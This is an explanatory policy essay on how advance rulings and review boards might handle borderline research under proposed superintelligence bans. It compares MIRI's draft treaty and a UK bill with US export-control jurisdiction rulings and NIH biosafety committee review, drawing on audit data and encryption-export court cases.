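# Advance rulings and review boards for borderline AI research

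## Why a ban on AI research needs a way to ask in advance

An advance ruling is an official answer, given before an activity starts, on whether a rule covers that activity. Some fields already have such procedures. A US exporter who cannot tell whether a product counts as a munition can ask the State Department by filing a commodity jurisdiction request. A biologist planning a genetic-engineering experiment may first have to submit the plan to an institutional biosafety committee, a type of review board. A ruling is binding if the authority that gave it must honour it, provided the applicant stated the facts truthfully and they have not changed.

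Neither Britain nor the United States has a body that issues advance rulings on AI research. No other government appears to have set one up, although this is less certain for China, South Korea and the European Union. Proposals to prohibit some AI research create the need for one. Any prohibition will produce borderline projects, which a reasonable reader of the rules could consider either legal or illegal, and the people running them will want to know which before they risk a prison sentence.

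### The proposed bans

The proposed bans target artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In 2025 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined over 800 other prominent figures in calling for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely, as one signatory recalls in a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. That November a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published the text of a possible treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last decades.

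Bills followed in the United States and Britain in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill from the campaign group ControlAI. Neither bill looks likely to pass. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills rarely become law in Britain, and that Sanders's bill conflicts with the Trump administration's support for AI development. The British government will not back Sobel's bill but is considering narrower measures (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

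These texts differ in how far they reach into research. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. The British bill would criminalize one line of research, the automation of AI research. MIRI's draft reaches furthest into research on algorithms and chips, and it is the only one of the three known to give researchers a way to ask questions.

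### Why restrict research as well as computing

The MIRI draft first limits the computing power used to train AI models, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need neither. Models that already exist when the agreement takes effect may not be trained further with more than 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

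A cap on computing would stop capability from growing only if methods stopped improving. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms have historically cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes C operations today would take C/3^t after t years. Setting 10^24/3^t equal to 10^22 gives t ≈ 4.2, so in a little over four years a 10^22 run, small enough to escape monitoring, could match a 10^24 run, which is at the prohibition line today. A 10^22 run takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities. The coalition could keep lowering its thresholds, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller machines and eventually consumer computers, which the MIRI team considers perhaps impossible and certainly undesirable.

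Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another jump might come with little warning. An approach to AI outside deep learning might need so little hardware that chip controls would miss it.

The case for banning research as well as capping training is stronger if better algorithms can be found without much computing, and the evidence on that is mixed. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate by a MIRI colleague, Peter Barnett, that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop. No known detection method would reliably find all clusters of that size. But engineers report that many ideas that work in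 small experiments fail at scale, and Scher cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues in which the benefit of several of the most consequential innovations depended on the scale of training. If most important advances are like that, a cap on training would slow algorithmic progress too and a separate research ban would add less, though Barnett's estimate makes it hard to rely on this.

### The objections

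Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They concede that their plan would forgo useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry, give up the American lead and create openings for authoritarian abuse. The last worry has a concrete basis in their Article IX, which would verify the research ban through interviews with researchers, auditors inside selected organisations and monitoring of where people in sensitive fields work. An alternative Article IX, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also have officials track researchers' "whereabouts".

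The team answers that without a halt, a handful of people may end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more than any inspectorate could. That answer will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is near. Someone who doubts it will see surveillance of scientists as a response to a speculative harm. Even on MIRI's premises, the danger of misuse remains. Scher warns that verification measures without adequate safeguards could serve political repression or the suppression of legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could do collateral damage by implementing the restrictions badly. Restrictions on what researchers may publish also raise free-speech objections.

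### Two wordings of the same article

Article VIII of MIRI's draft defines Restricted Research. An international office, the Research Controls division, then sorts it into Controlled Research, which may go ahead under monitoring, and Banned Research, which may not. States must not assist Banned Research in any way, including through funding, hosting, teaching and publishing. The definition of Restricted Research therefore matters a great deal, and the draft has circulated with two versions of it. The version in *Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It website is much broader than the one in the 2025 paper.

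| Subject | Website wording | Wording in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency | Improvements that significantly raise capability towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computing needed |
| Decentralised training | All of it, plus methods optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that aim to evade the FLOP limits |
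| AI other than machine learning | All research | Only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |
| Specific applications | No exemption | Exempt if they do not advance general cognitive capabilities |
| AI chips | Better fabrication and better designs | The same |

Suppose a hospital group devises a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training) and uses it to train a tumour-detection model with 20 per cent less computing. Under the website's wording, the project is Restricted Research, because optimizers are among the methods used to create frontier models and any gain in efficiency counts. Under the paper's wording it probably is not, because medical diagnosis is a named exemption and a 20 per cent saving is hardly dramatic. The two texts also treat a logician's work on symbolic reasoning differently.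 The website's text covers it for its subject alone, while the paper's covers it only if it would "materially advance" towards superintelligence.

The paper's narrow wording leaves much ordinary science unrestricted, but it also makes it harder to tell what the rule covers. Under the broad wording, most researchers can work out that the rule covers them and need only ask whether their work is Controlled or Banned. Under the narrow wording, they must first forecast what their results will do and judge whether the effect would be material, significant or dramatic. If the hospital's optimizer turned out to work just as well on general-purpose language models, for example, two careful lawyers could disagree about whether the medical exemption still applied.

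MIRI's *Summary* of the draft follows the narrow text, but Scher and colleagues' notes on Article VIII still describe a ban on "all research that might make AIs more efficient to train". A court that used the notes to interpret the article could rule that the ban covers the optimizer after all.

### The duty to answer, and what it leaves open

Both wordings partly address this problem by requiring the Research Controls division to interpret the boundaries of Restricted Research and answer questions about them, including in response to "requests from researchers or organizations". The same duty applies to the boundary between Controlled and Banned Research. A researcher may also ask the division to move a boundary. The MIRI team models this role on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that makes everyday decisions about what counts as a nuclear secret.

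That is the beginning of an advance-ruling procedure, but the draft provides almost none of the details. It does not specify what a request must contain or how much of an unpublished idea the applicant has to reveal. It also sets no deadline for an answer, so a researcher could wait indefinitely. By contrast, Article XI gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another government's concern about compliance and five days to provide clarification.

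The largest gap is that no clause obliges the domestic agency, which would impose the penalties under Article IX, to follow the international division's answer. A favourable answer could also soon be out of date. The head of the treaty's technical body may change the boundaries of Restricted Research immediately if delay would pose a security risk, and the change stands for thirty days before the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, has to approve it. The draft does not protect someone who began work relying on the earlier boundary.

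A researcher who thought an answer was wrong could not appeal it, because only states can use the dispute procedure. It is also unsettled whether the answers would be published. Keeping them secret would leave applicants with no earlier answers to guide them, but publishing them in full might disclose methods the treaty is meant to contain.

### How a ruling differs from a licence, guidance and self-classification

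A licence is permission to do something that a rule covers. For example, the draft requires approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The state concerned must give the technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the total computing, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve before training begins. There is no question that the rule applies to these runs. An advance ruling determines whether a rule applies, and an applicant whom the rule does not cover needs no permission.

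General guidance explains a rule but doesn't decide individual cases. Article IX would have each domestic agency maintain relationships with researchers in areas adjacent to Restricted Research and tell them what the categories are. This would help the many people whose work is far from the restricted categories, but the hospital group with its optimizer would still have to apply those categories to its own case.

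Without a ruling or a licence, researchers must rely on self-classification, deciding for themselves, at their own legal risk, whether the rule applies. ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, published before the bill reached Parliament, works this way. It would make pursuing automated AI research and development an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The draft defines this as enabling AI systems to do such research "to a substantial extent" and with material autonomy. A doctoral student who leaves a coding agent running overnight to choose and refine training experiments would have to guess whether one night's work is substantial, because the draft has no procedure for asking.

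It does have a defence, but it would be of little help to this student. The accused must show that they did not intend to take part in activities that would or might amount to an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Anyone who noticed that the project was borderline and went ahead would struggle to meet the second requirement. A separate self-reporting scheme would cover accidental or unintended results, but it too operates only after the event.

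Researchers who have to judge for themselves whether their work is legal will make mistakes in both directions. Cautious researchers will drop lawful projects. Scher guesses that criminalisation would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Deterrence that strong would probably stop some lawful work too. Bold researchers will mistake banned work for lawful work, and prosecuting them won't make a published algorithm secret again. Supporters of a ban therefore also have a reason to want researchers to ask early.

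### Reviewing plans before the work begins

The closest thing to a worked-out proposal for checking AI research in advance is in Scher's June 2026 catalogue of 28 ways to verify a research ban. One entry is pre-registration. Organisations and researchers whose legitimate work is close to prohibited research would have to file their plans with the verification authorities, who would screen them for likely breaches. Another is pre-publication review, in which the same people would submit their results before publishing them.

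Scher's main argument for pre-registration is that it would stop people from doing prohibited research by accident. It would also make excuses harder, because any prohibited work that still took place would mean that either the authorities had misclassified the plan or someone had evaded registration, which would itself be a flagrant violation. On this reasoning, a misclassified plan is the authorities' mistake, which comes close to making clearance binding, though Scher does not propose legal protection for cleared researchers. Pre-registration is also a duty imposed on selected organisations. The hospital group might never be selected, and pre-registration would not give it a right to an answer.

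Scher is less worried about the speed of reviews than about their accuracy. Ethics boards for research on human subjects and US reviews of clinical trials are slow, but software could screen AI research plans much faster, and automated classifiers could do the same for finished papers. Accuracy is the harder problem because, as Scher concedes, the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. The paper's narrow wording of Article VIII requires such a prediction, so a reviewer with the full research plan could still get the answer wrong.

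## How export-control offices rule on what is covered

For decades, export-control officials have told companies whether a rule covers a particular product. Their task is usually easier than reviewing AI research plans would be, because the product already exists when they see it. The United States has two such procedures because two departments share control of sensitive exports. The State Department controls weapons and other defence items, which are listed on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, and describes the more sensitive ones on the Commerce Control List.

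A company that wants to export a product has to work out for itself whether State or Commerce controls it. A mistake can be serious because State requires a licence for nearly every destination, and US law blocks most sales of munitions-list items to China, while many Commerce-controlled products need no licence for most countries. A company that cannot tell which department controls its product can send State a commodity jurisdiction request. If it knows that Commerce controls the product but not which entry of the control list applies, it can send Commerce a classification request.

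### Asking whether a product is a munition

The applicant starts by filing Form DS-4076 online. The current rule, eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, requires the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) to determine whether the munitions list covers the article or service. Applicants do not have to register with DDTC first, as arms manufacturers must. They can also use the procedure to ask the department to remove a product from the list, although it must give Congress 30 days' notice before doing so, according to eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction*.

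The State Department's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026) estimates that completing the form takes about four hours. State generally accepts requests only from the original manufacturer or someone the manufacturer has authorised, because the manufacturer knows how the product was developed and who has bought it. Several members of the public asked this year to file requests about other people's products, to report suspected illegal exports. State refused and pointed them to its tip line. DDTC's *Commodity Jurisdiction (CJ) FAQs* (2011) explained that each form covers a single item and must leave out classified information.

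The directorate then consults the Departments of Defense and Commerce and, in some cases, other agencies and industry. It decides case by case, considering the product's form (its shape and composition), fit (how it connects to other equipment), function and performance. The applicant supplies specifications, brochures and a history of the product's design, development and use. Officials apply a separate test to unlisted products that may give a critical military or intelligence advantage, considering their function and performance and the controls other countries impose. The buyer's identity does not affect the ruling, so a civilian product is still classed as civilian when a foreign army orders it.

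State must send a preliminary response within 10 working days of receiving a complete request, but the rule sets no deadline for the final determination. After 45 days without one, the applicant may write to the director of the Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy and ask for expedited processing. In 2011, State's own goal for final determinations was 60 days.

An applicant who disagrees with the determination can appeal to the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Defense Trade Controls, who has 30 days to reply in writing. A second appeal, for which the rule sets no time limit, goes to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs. Both officials work for the department that made the original decision, so nobody outside the department reviews the decision at either stage.

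While a request is pending, the product is treated as a munition and generally stays under the State Department's control until the department decides otherwise, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress. A company that wants to export in the meantime must register with the department and obtain its approval. A company confident in its own reading of the list may therefore do better not to file a request.

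A favourable determination only identifies the department that issues any licence. BIS's *What is a Commodity Jurisdiction request* states that a determination "is not a license or approval to export". ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, tells exporters that determinations are binding but open to reconsideration, and warns that statements in a request can lead to criminal liability. Some determinations have remained in effect after the lists changed. Commerce's list now uses the phrase "specially designed" to cover parts made for controlled products, but BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that a part can fall outside that definition if State once ruled that it was not a munition and Commerce's list at the time did not control it as specially designed.

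Few companies use the procedure, and the number seems to be falling. The State Department estimated 600 requests a year in its *60-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2019), 400 in its *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2022), and 300 in its 2026 notice. These are forecasts of paperwork, and the department gives no reason for the decline. Clearer lists may have left fewer products in doubt, or companies may have decided that asking is not worth the wait.

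### Asking which entry applies

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles classification requests. It normally accepts up to six items per request and requires brochures, papers or precise specifications detailed enough to classify them. The applicant must also propose the entry that seems to fit and explain why in terms of its technical parameters. An applicant who cannot choose an entry must describe the ambiguity that prevented the choice. The applicant, who knows the product best, therefore does much of the analysis, and the official has a specific claim to check.

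*Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* requires BIS to answer a classification request within 14 calendar days. BIS replies with the number of a control-list entry or with the designation "EAR99", which means no entry describes the item. Companies can usually export EAR99 items without a licence, unless the buyer or the destination is restricted.

The reply does not settle whether Commerce controls the item. BIS's *The Jurisdictional Scope of Commodity Classification Determinations and Advisory Opinions* (2010) explains that BIS has no legal authority to decide that. BIS amended its regulations to say that nobody may rely on a classification as a government decision that the item falls under Commerce rather than State, and it began printing a warning on every classification it issued. A company can hold an official letter placing its product on the Commerce list and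 still break the law by exporting it without a licence from State. The regulations are inconsistent on this point, because the section that sets the 14-day deadline still describes the reply as telling the applicant "whether or not the item is subject to" Commerce's regulations.

A classification does not determine whether BIS would grant a licence. An exporter with a particular sale in mind can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which is due within 30 days, but a favourable opinion does not oblige BIS to issue the licence later.

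A manufacturer that has slightly altered an uncontrolled part may ask BIS to confirm that the changes are too minor to make it "specially designed". Commerce cannot decide this alone, and BIS can give the confirmation only if State and Defense also agree. The three departments consider how much the part contributes to the performance of the controlled product, how much it has in common with uncontrolled parts, and the effect on national security and foreign policy.

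In January 2025, BIS added a procedure that let AI developers seek confirmation that a new control-list entry did not cover their models. The entry concerned model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It excluded any model trained with less computing than it would take to match the most advanced published model, judged by an average of widely used benchmarks. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule behind the entry and would not enforce it in the meantime, so the procedure probably saw little use. It also applied to finished models, not to research. Even so, it shows how much judgement a numerical test can require. Officials would have had to choose the benchmarks and estimate how much computing it takes to match somebody else's model. The right answer could also change whenever anyone published a stronger model.

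Recent processing times are easier to find for licences than for rulings. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. In a survey of technology exporters by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, more than half reported average reviews of over 180 days, and nearly a third reported reviews of more than 300 days, according to its *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. The figures need not conflict, since technology exporters' applications may be harder than most, and companies with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Neither source measures how long a classification or jurisdiction ruling takes today.

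### How the two procedures performed around 2000

The most detailed public evidence on the rulings is GAO's 2002 audit, which covered fiscal years 1998 to 2001. Officials have rewritten much of both lists since then, so the figures below are historical. The National Security Council, which advises the president, set the time limits for jurisdiction requests in 1996 guidance, after Commerce had wrongly classified missile technology that then went to China.

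| Stage | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce answers a classification request | 14 days | Median 39 days; 13 per cent on time |
| Commerce advises State on a jurisdiction request | 35 days, or 45 in extraordinary cases | Median 81 days |
| Defense advises State on a jurisdiction request | 35 days, or 45 in extraordinary cases | Median 69 days |
| State makes an initial determination | 55 days | More than 75 days in the files that recorded it |
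| State issues the final determination | 95 days at most, including disputes between departments | Median 118 days; 62 per cent late |

The State Department made 802 jurisdiction determinations between October 1997 and May 2001, and a quarter of them took twice the 95-day maximum. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management of the Commerce Control List and Related Processes Should Be Improved* (2001) reports that the requests State completed in fiscal 2000 had taken 163 days on average. Another 114 were still open after the 95-day limit, and the oldest had been pending for nearly five and a half years.

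Much of the delay came from staffing and priorities. Defense had just one person administering jurisdiction requests. Officials at Commerce and Defense told GAO that they put licence applications first, and Commerce managers said they did this because an executive order set deadlines for their licence applications. The law also set a deadline for classifications, but in practice it was given less priority. Applicants contributed to the delay too, as Commerce officials estimated that about 80 per cent of classification requests needed extra research because companies had left out technical details.

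Disagreement between departments added to the delays. When Commerce and Defense both advised State on a jurisdiction request, their advice conflicted 35 per cent of the time, and those requests took State a median of 51 additional days. The 1996 guidance allowed State to issue an initial determination on day 55 without waiting for advice, and this would become final unless another department objected within five days. Officials at Commerce and Defense admitted that they prioritized a request once they received an initial determination. State still preferred to wait for their views, and it rejected GAO's recommendation that it follow the guidance, citing its deference to Defense on national security. State said its processing times were already improving, but it did not give GAO the data to check this.

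Some companies lost sales because of the delays, since pending items stay under State's stricter rules. One company waited more than a year for a determination and could not compete for a large contract in China. State finally ruled that Commerce controlled the product, as it did in 36 per cent of the cases it resolved. Officials from two companies said that the delays had made them reluctant to request another determination. Slow determinations can therefore lead companies to go back to classifying products themselves, which is the problem the procedure is meant to solve.

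In 33 cases about space equipment, the procedure stopped. Congress had moved commercial satellites and "related items" from Commerce's control to State's, and the departments could not agree on what "related" covered. The National Security Council told State to put the requests on hold while it reviewed the dispute. Most of them had been open since 1999. Four companies told GAO that they were exporting their space items through State in the meantime, while another used Commerce's looser system on Commerce's advice. Neither department gave companies with frozen requests any written guidance.

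### The dispute over Commerce's accuracy

Commerce completed 12,457 classification requests over the four years and referred only 40 of them to State and Defense. The three departments agreed that 12 of the 40 concerned State-controlled items and that 9 belonged to Commerce. Another 18 needed a full jurisdiction review, and the applicant withdrew the remaining one. Most of the requests Commerce referred were therefore outside its control or in serious doubt.

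GAO identified at least 253 more requests that appeared to meet the criteria for referral. Commerce had returned 212 of these without classifying the item and told the company that State controlled it or should review it. State did not know about these companies, and several firms failed to register with State as the law required. Commerce had classified the remaining 41 by itself, and most of those involved items in categories that appeared on both departments' lists.

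Commerce rejected the findings. In the rebuttal that GAO printed with the audit, it argued that it could not have misclassified the 212 items because it had never classified them. It said that 39 cases remained, because GAO had counted two of them twice, and that its engineers had classified all 39 correctly. Those 39 cases were less than a third of one per cent of all requests. Commerce also defended its narrow reading of the referral criteria, which covered items designed for military use or "derived from" such items. Officials at State and Defense thought that it should refer most requests, if not all. Commerce replied that such a broad reading could require it to refer a Barbie walkie-talkie, because Motorola had designed the first portable FM two-way radio for the US Army in 1940.

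GAO answered that it had never described the 253 cases as misclassifications. Its evidence of actual errors was a few separate examples. In one, a company had obtained a Commerce classification that let it ship explosive detectors to most countries without a licence. A competitor exporting the same devices under State's rules complained, and State ruled that the devices were munitions. Commerce said it could not respond to the example properly because GAO withheld the details to protect company secrets.

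Commerce was right that these figures do not give an error rate. A small test by its inspector general in 1999 comes closer. The inspector general asked Defense analysts to re-examine 103 items that Commerce had classified, nearly all of them chosen at random. The files on 20 items held too little information to judge. The analysts disagreed with Commerce on five of the rest, or about 6 per cent. They thought that State should have decided jurisdiction in two of those cases, and they preferred a different entry on Commerce's list in the other three. Commerce conceded one of the five. The true rate could be lower, because Defense wanted a larger role in the process and its analysts were therefore not neutral. No comparable test exists for State's determinations. GAO did not assess whether they were correct, although the inspector general found two cases in which State had ruled wrongly without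 consulting Commerce or Defense.

When GAO published *Defense Trade* in 2005, Commerce and Defense had hired more staff, but the departments had not carried out the other recommendations.

### When the item was research code

In the early 1990s, two applicants used the commodity jurisdiction procedure for work close to research. The munitions list then included encryption software, so a cryptographer who put a program on the internet could be exporting a munition without a licence. Court records from the applicants' later lawsuits describe how the State Department handled their requests.

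Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government restricted encryption but exempted hash functions, which compress a message into a short fingerprint. Bernstein thought the distinction silly, and Snuffle showed that a strong hash function could easily be the core of an encryption system. In June 1992 he asked the State Department about the program's two source files and an academic paper on its method. The department replied in August that Snuffle was a munition. It described Snuffle as a stand-alone cryptographic algorithm and added that a commercial product containing it might be ruled on differently.

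The reply left Bernstein unsure whether he could publish the mathematics paper. In July 1993 he sent separate requests for five items: the paper, each of the two source files, an explanation of how to use Snuffle, and instructions for programming a computer to run it. In October the State Department ruled that the munitions list covered all five. The department said that the paper was not a munition only after he sued in 1995.

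Phil Karn, an engineer, tested the boundary more deliberately. In February 1994 he asked about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption programs. State took less than three weeks to decide that it had no jurisdiction over the book, because the book was in the public domain. Karn then submitted a floppy disk containing the same code. In May State ruled that the disk was a munition because it held each program in a separate file, which a user could easily compile and run. Karn lost at both levels of appeal, the first of which took four months and the second six.

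State's reasoning about the disk had some basis, because under a test of function and performance, a file that a computer can run differs from a page that somebody has to type or scan. But the distinction did little to contain the knowledge, since any foreign reader who bought the book could recreate the disk. Bernstein and Karn both argued in court that the controls violated their freedom of speech, and Bernstein had more success. At the end of 1996 the government moved most encryption software to Commerce's list. Exporters must still submit classification requests for some encryption products, and a coordinator at Fort Meade, the home of the National Security Agency, reviews the requests.

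### What carries over to AI research

A ruling office for AI research could copy several features of these procedures. It could let people ask for a ruling without first registering as a regulated laboratory and, like BIS, require them to propose an answer and defend it. It could also decide whether a rule applies separately from whether to grant permission. Under the MIRI draft, an applicant might argue that a project falls outside Restricted Research and, if the office disagreed, then argue that it is Controlled rather than Banned.

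The American experience also shows the danger of rulings that bind only the office that gave them. The exporter of explosive detectors had an official classification, but another department still reached the opposite conclusion. Under MIRI's draft, the same conflict could arise between its international division and the domestic agencies. Having the same staff handle rulings and licences looks risky too, because they might well put approving training runs first, as Commerce's licensing officers did with licence applications.

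The dispute over the walkie-talkie is relevant to how a research ban should be worded. Analysts from Defense disagreed with Commerce about a few entries, even though Commerce described classification as an objective task in which engineers match a product's specifications to numbers on a list. The longest disputes, however, concerned phrases such as "derived from" a military item and "related items" for satellites. A limit on FLOP resembles the numerical entries, while "materially advance" in MIRI's narrower text resembles the disputed phrases. MIRI's broader text has a problem like the walkie-talkie's, because much ordinary machine learning uses methods that also help build frontier models.

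The main test that export officials apply would be much harder to transfer to research plans. Form, fit, function and performance are properties of something that exists. Officials can read a product's specifications, and if two departments disagree, they can go back to the product. Even Bernstein and Karn submitted finished code. A research plan has no performance to measure and no design history yet. Suppose the hospital group from the earlier example asks for a ruling before it develops its optimizer. The ruling may depend on whether the method also speeds up the training of general-purpose language models, which nobody can test yet. An optical lens stays the same until its manufacturer redesigns it, but a research project may change direction after a favourable ruling in ways that the applicants did not foresee.

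The rule for pending requests would also transfer badly. An exporter waiting for State's ruling can sell the product at home or apply for a State licence. A researcher whose project might be Banned would have no licence to apply for, so the equivalent rule would stop the work completely until the office replied, which would take about four months at the median speed GAO recorded.

The office could let researchers run a small pilot first and submit the code and results with the request, so that officials have something to inspect. That would bring the procedure closer to the one that Bernstein and Karn used, and it might work where the concern is the use of a method at scale. It would help little where the idea itself is dangerous, because the applicants would already have discovered the method by the time the office ruled that it was Banned.

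## How biosafety committees review experiments before they start

Biosafety committees review experiments before they are done, which is closer to what a ban on AI research would require than the work of export officials, who mostly rule on existing products. In the United States, the committees follow the Guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. The current version, NIH (2024), covers experiments with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, meaning DNA or RNA that researchers have joined together or built themselves. It applies to all such experiments at any institution that receives NIH money for this kind of research, even if someone else pays for the particular experiment.

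### Six categories of experiment

The Guidelines sort experiments into six categories, and each has its own requirements before work can start.

| Category | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Using an exact copy of a DNA sequence found in nature | None under the Guidelines |
| Notice | Creating a genetically modified mouse that needs only the lowest level of containment | Researcher registers the work with the committee when it starts; the committee reviews it without holding it up |
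| Committee approval | Adding genes to a disease-causing bacterium | Committee approves first |
| Committee approval, human subjects | Transferring engineered genes into trial participants | Committee and all other relevant authorities approve first |
| Committee and NIH staff | Cloning the gene for botulinum toxin | NIH staff set the containment conditions and the committee approves |
| Committee and NIH director | Giving a microbe a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally, if that could make a disease harder to control | NIH invites public comment for at least 15 days, then the director and the committee approve |

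Most of this sorting relies on facts that researchers know in advance. The Guidelines place disease-causing organisms in four risk groups, based on how serious the disease is and whether treatments exist. Cloning a toxin gene needs NIH's involvement if the toxin's typical lethal dose is less than 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. Growing more than 10 litres of engineered culture needs committee approval. Under the Guidelines, an experiment starts when the nucleic acids enter an organism, cell or virus, so a biologist can design one in detail without asking anyone.

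Reviewers still have to use some judgement, and NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process". An organism assembled from several sources may be more dangerous than any of them. Reviewers should start by assuming that each sequence will work as it did in its original host, and they may require stricter containment until they know more. If the Guidelines do not explicitly cover an experiment, the committee cannot let it begin until NIH has set the containment level. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells researchers who are unsure of an experiment's category to register it.

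One provision of the NIH Guidelines comes close to an advance ruling on a research plan. If a biosafety committee cannot tell whether a drug-resistance experiment needs the NIH director's approval, it can ask NIH's Office of Science Policy, which will decide. The provision sets no deadline for the answer, and only the committee can use it. Researchers can, however, petition the same office to set containment for an experiment the Guidelines do not cover.

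### Who decides, and what an approval is worth

A committee must have at least five members, who together can assess the safety of the research. At least two must have no other connection with the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. NIH suggests local health officials or people active in environmental causes for these seats. Institutions that work with dangerous pathogens must also include a biological safety officer, who inspects the laboratories.

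The NIH rule bars members from reviewing a project they have worked on, expect to work on or have a direct financial interest in, except to supply information. In Columbia University's *Minutes* (2025), the chair opens the June meeting by reminding members of the conflict-of-interest policy. The rule addresses individual members' conflicts, but the committee still belongs to the institution that will receive the grant.

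Researchers need the committee's approval before they start, and they must submit later changes too. The approval gives them limited protection because it does not bind NIH as an advance ruling would. The NIH director has the final say on what the Guidelines mean, and both the researcher and the institution remain responsible for compliance. If NIH later concluded that a committee had put an experiment in the wrong category, it could still treat the work as a violation.

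If researchers break the Guidelines, NIH can suspend, limit or end funding for the project and for other recombinant research at the institution, or require the institution to get NIH's approval for some or all of its recombinant projects. Because one laboratory's carelessness can lead to others losing their grants, a university has a reason to police its staff. A biologist who misreads the Guidelines does not risk a life sentence like the one in ControlAI's draft bill.

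### One application at Michigan State

In June 2025 the committee at Michigan State University reviewed a project on the genes that help group B streptococcus cause disease. Under the Guidelines, the lead researcher makes the first assessment of how much containment an experiment needs. The researcher then files a registration that lists the source of the DNA, the inserted sequences, the host organism, and the vector that carries the DNA into the host. The researcher must also list any protein that a foreign gene will produce and specify the containment.

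Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025) records the review of a project using a bacterium. At a meeting scheduled for an hour and a half, members noted that everyone on the project had completed the required training, that the bacterium belonged to risk group 2, and that the work would take place at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four. They approved the registration "with edits" and asked the researcher to clarify several points, including a source missing from the form's section on nucleic acids.

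This was a review of laboratory safety. NIH tells committees to assess containment, facilities, procedures and staff training. It does not tell them to assess whether the findings could help someone make a more dangerous bacterium, which is the kind of question a ban on AI research would raise. The outcome was also typical of such reviews, since a committee worried about an experiment can ask for better containment instead of refusing it.

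### How long approval takes

Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* gives unusually detailed figures for its Bloomington campus in the year to June 2022.

| Type of submission | Average days, by quarter | Number completed in the year |
|---|---|---|
| New study, to first review by the full committee | 29 to 31 | |
| New study, to approval by the full committee | 51 to 71 | 24 |
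| New study, to a ruling that it was exempt | 29 to 42 | 14 |
| Major amendment | 15 to 63 | 16 |
| Minor amendment | 4 to 7 | 159 |

New studies reached the full committee in about a month, and approval took another 19 to 40 days on average. Much of that time was probably spent on questions and corrections like those at Michigan State.

Exempt studies waited an average of about 38 days, weighted by the number completed each quarter, which was longer than other new studies waited for their first review. The Guidelines do not require anyone to register exempt experiments, so these researchers waited more than five weeks to learn that they had no obligations under them. Someone whose AI project was probably lawful would be asking for the same kind of ruling. The numbers are small and the university does not explain the delay, but they suggest that easy cases will not move quickly unless an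 office gives them a separate track.

Minor amendments far outnumbered new studies and had a fast track, or something like it, with a median review time of one or two days. An AI project may also change direction every few weeks, so an office that handled each change as a new request would soon have more amendments than projects to review.

Comparable figures covering many biosafety committees are hard to find, but there is better evidence on the ethics boards that review research on people. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* examined 807 protocols at 15 boards. The median committee review took 57 days at three of the boards, twice the 28.5 days at the other twelve, and boards within the same university differed widely. Administrative checks took longer where each staff member handled more protocols, and less time where more staff were professionally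 certified. If biosafety committees vary as much, Indiana's figures may be a poor guide to other campuses.

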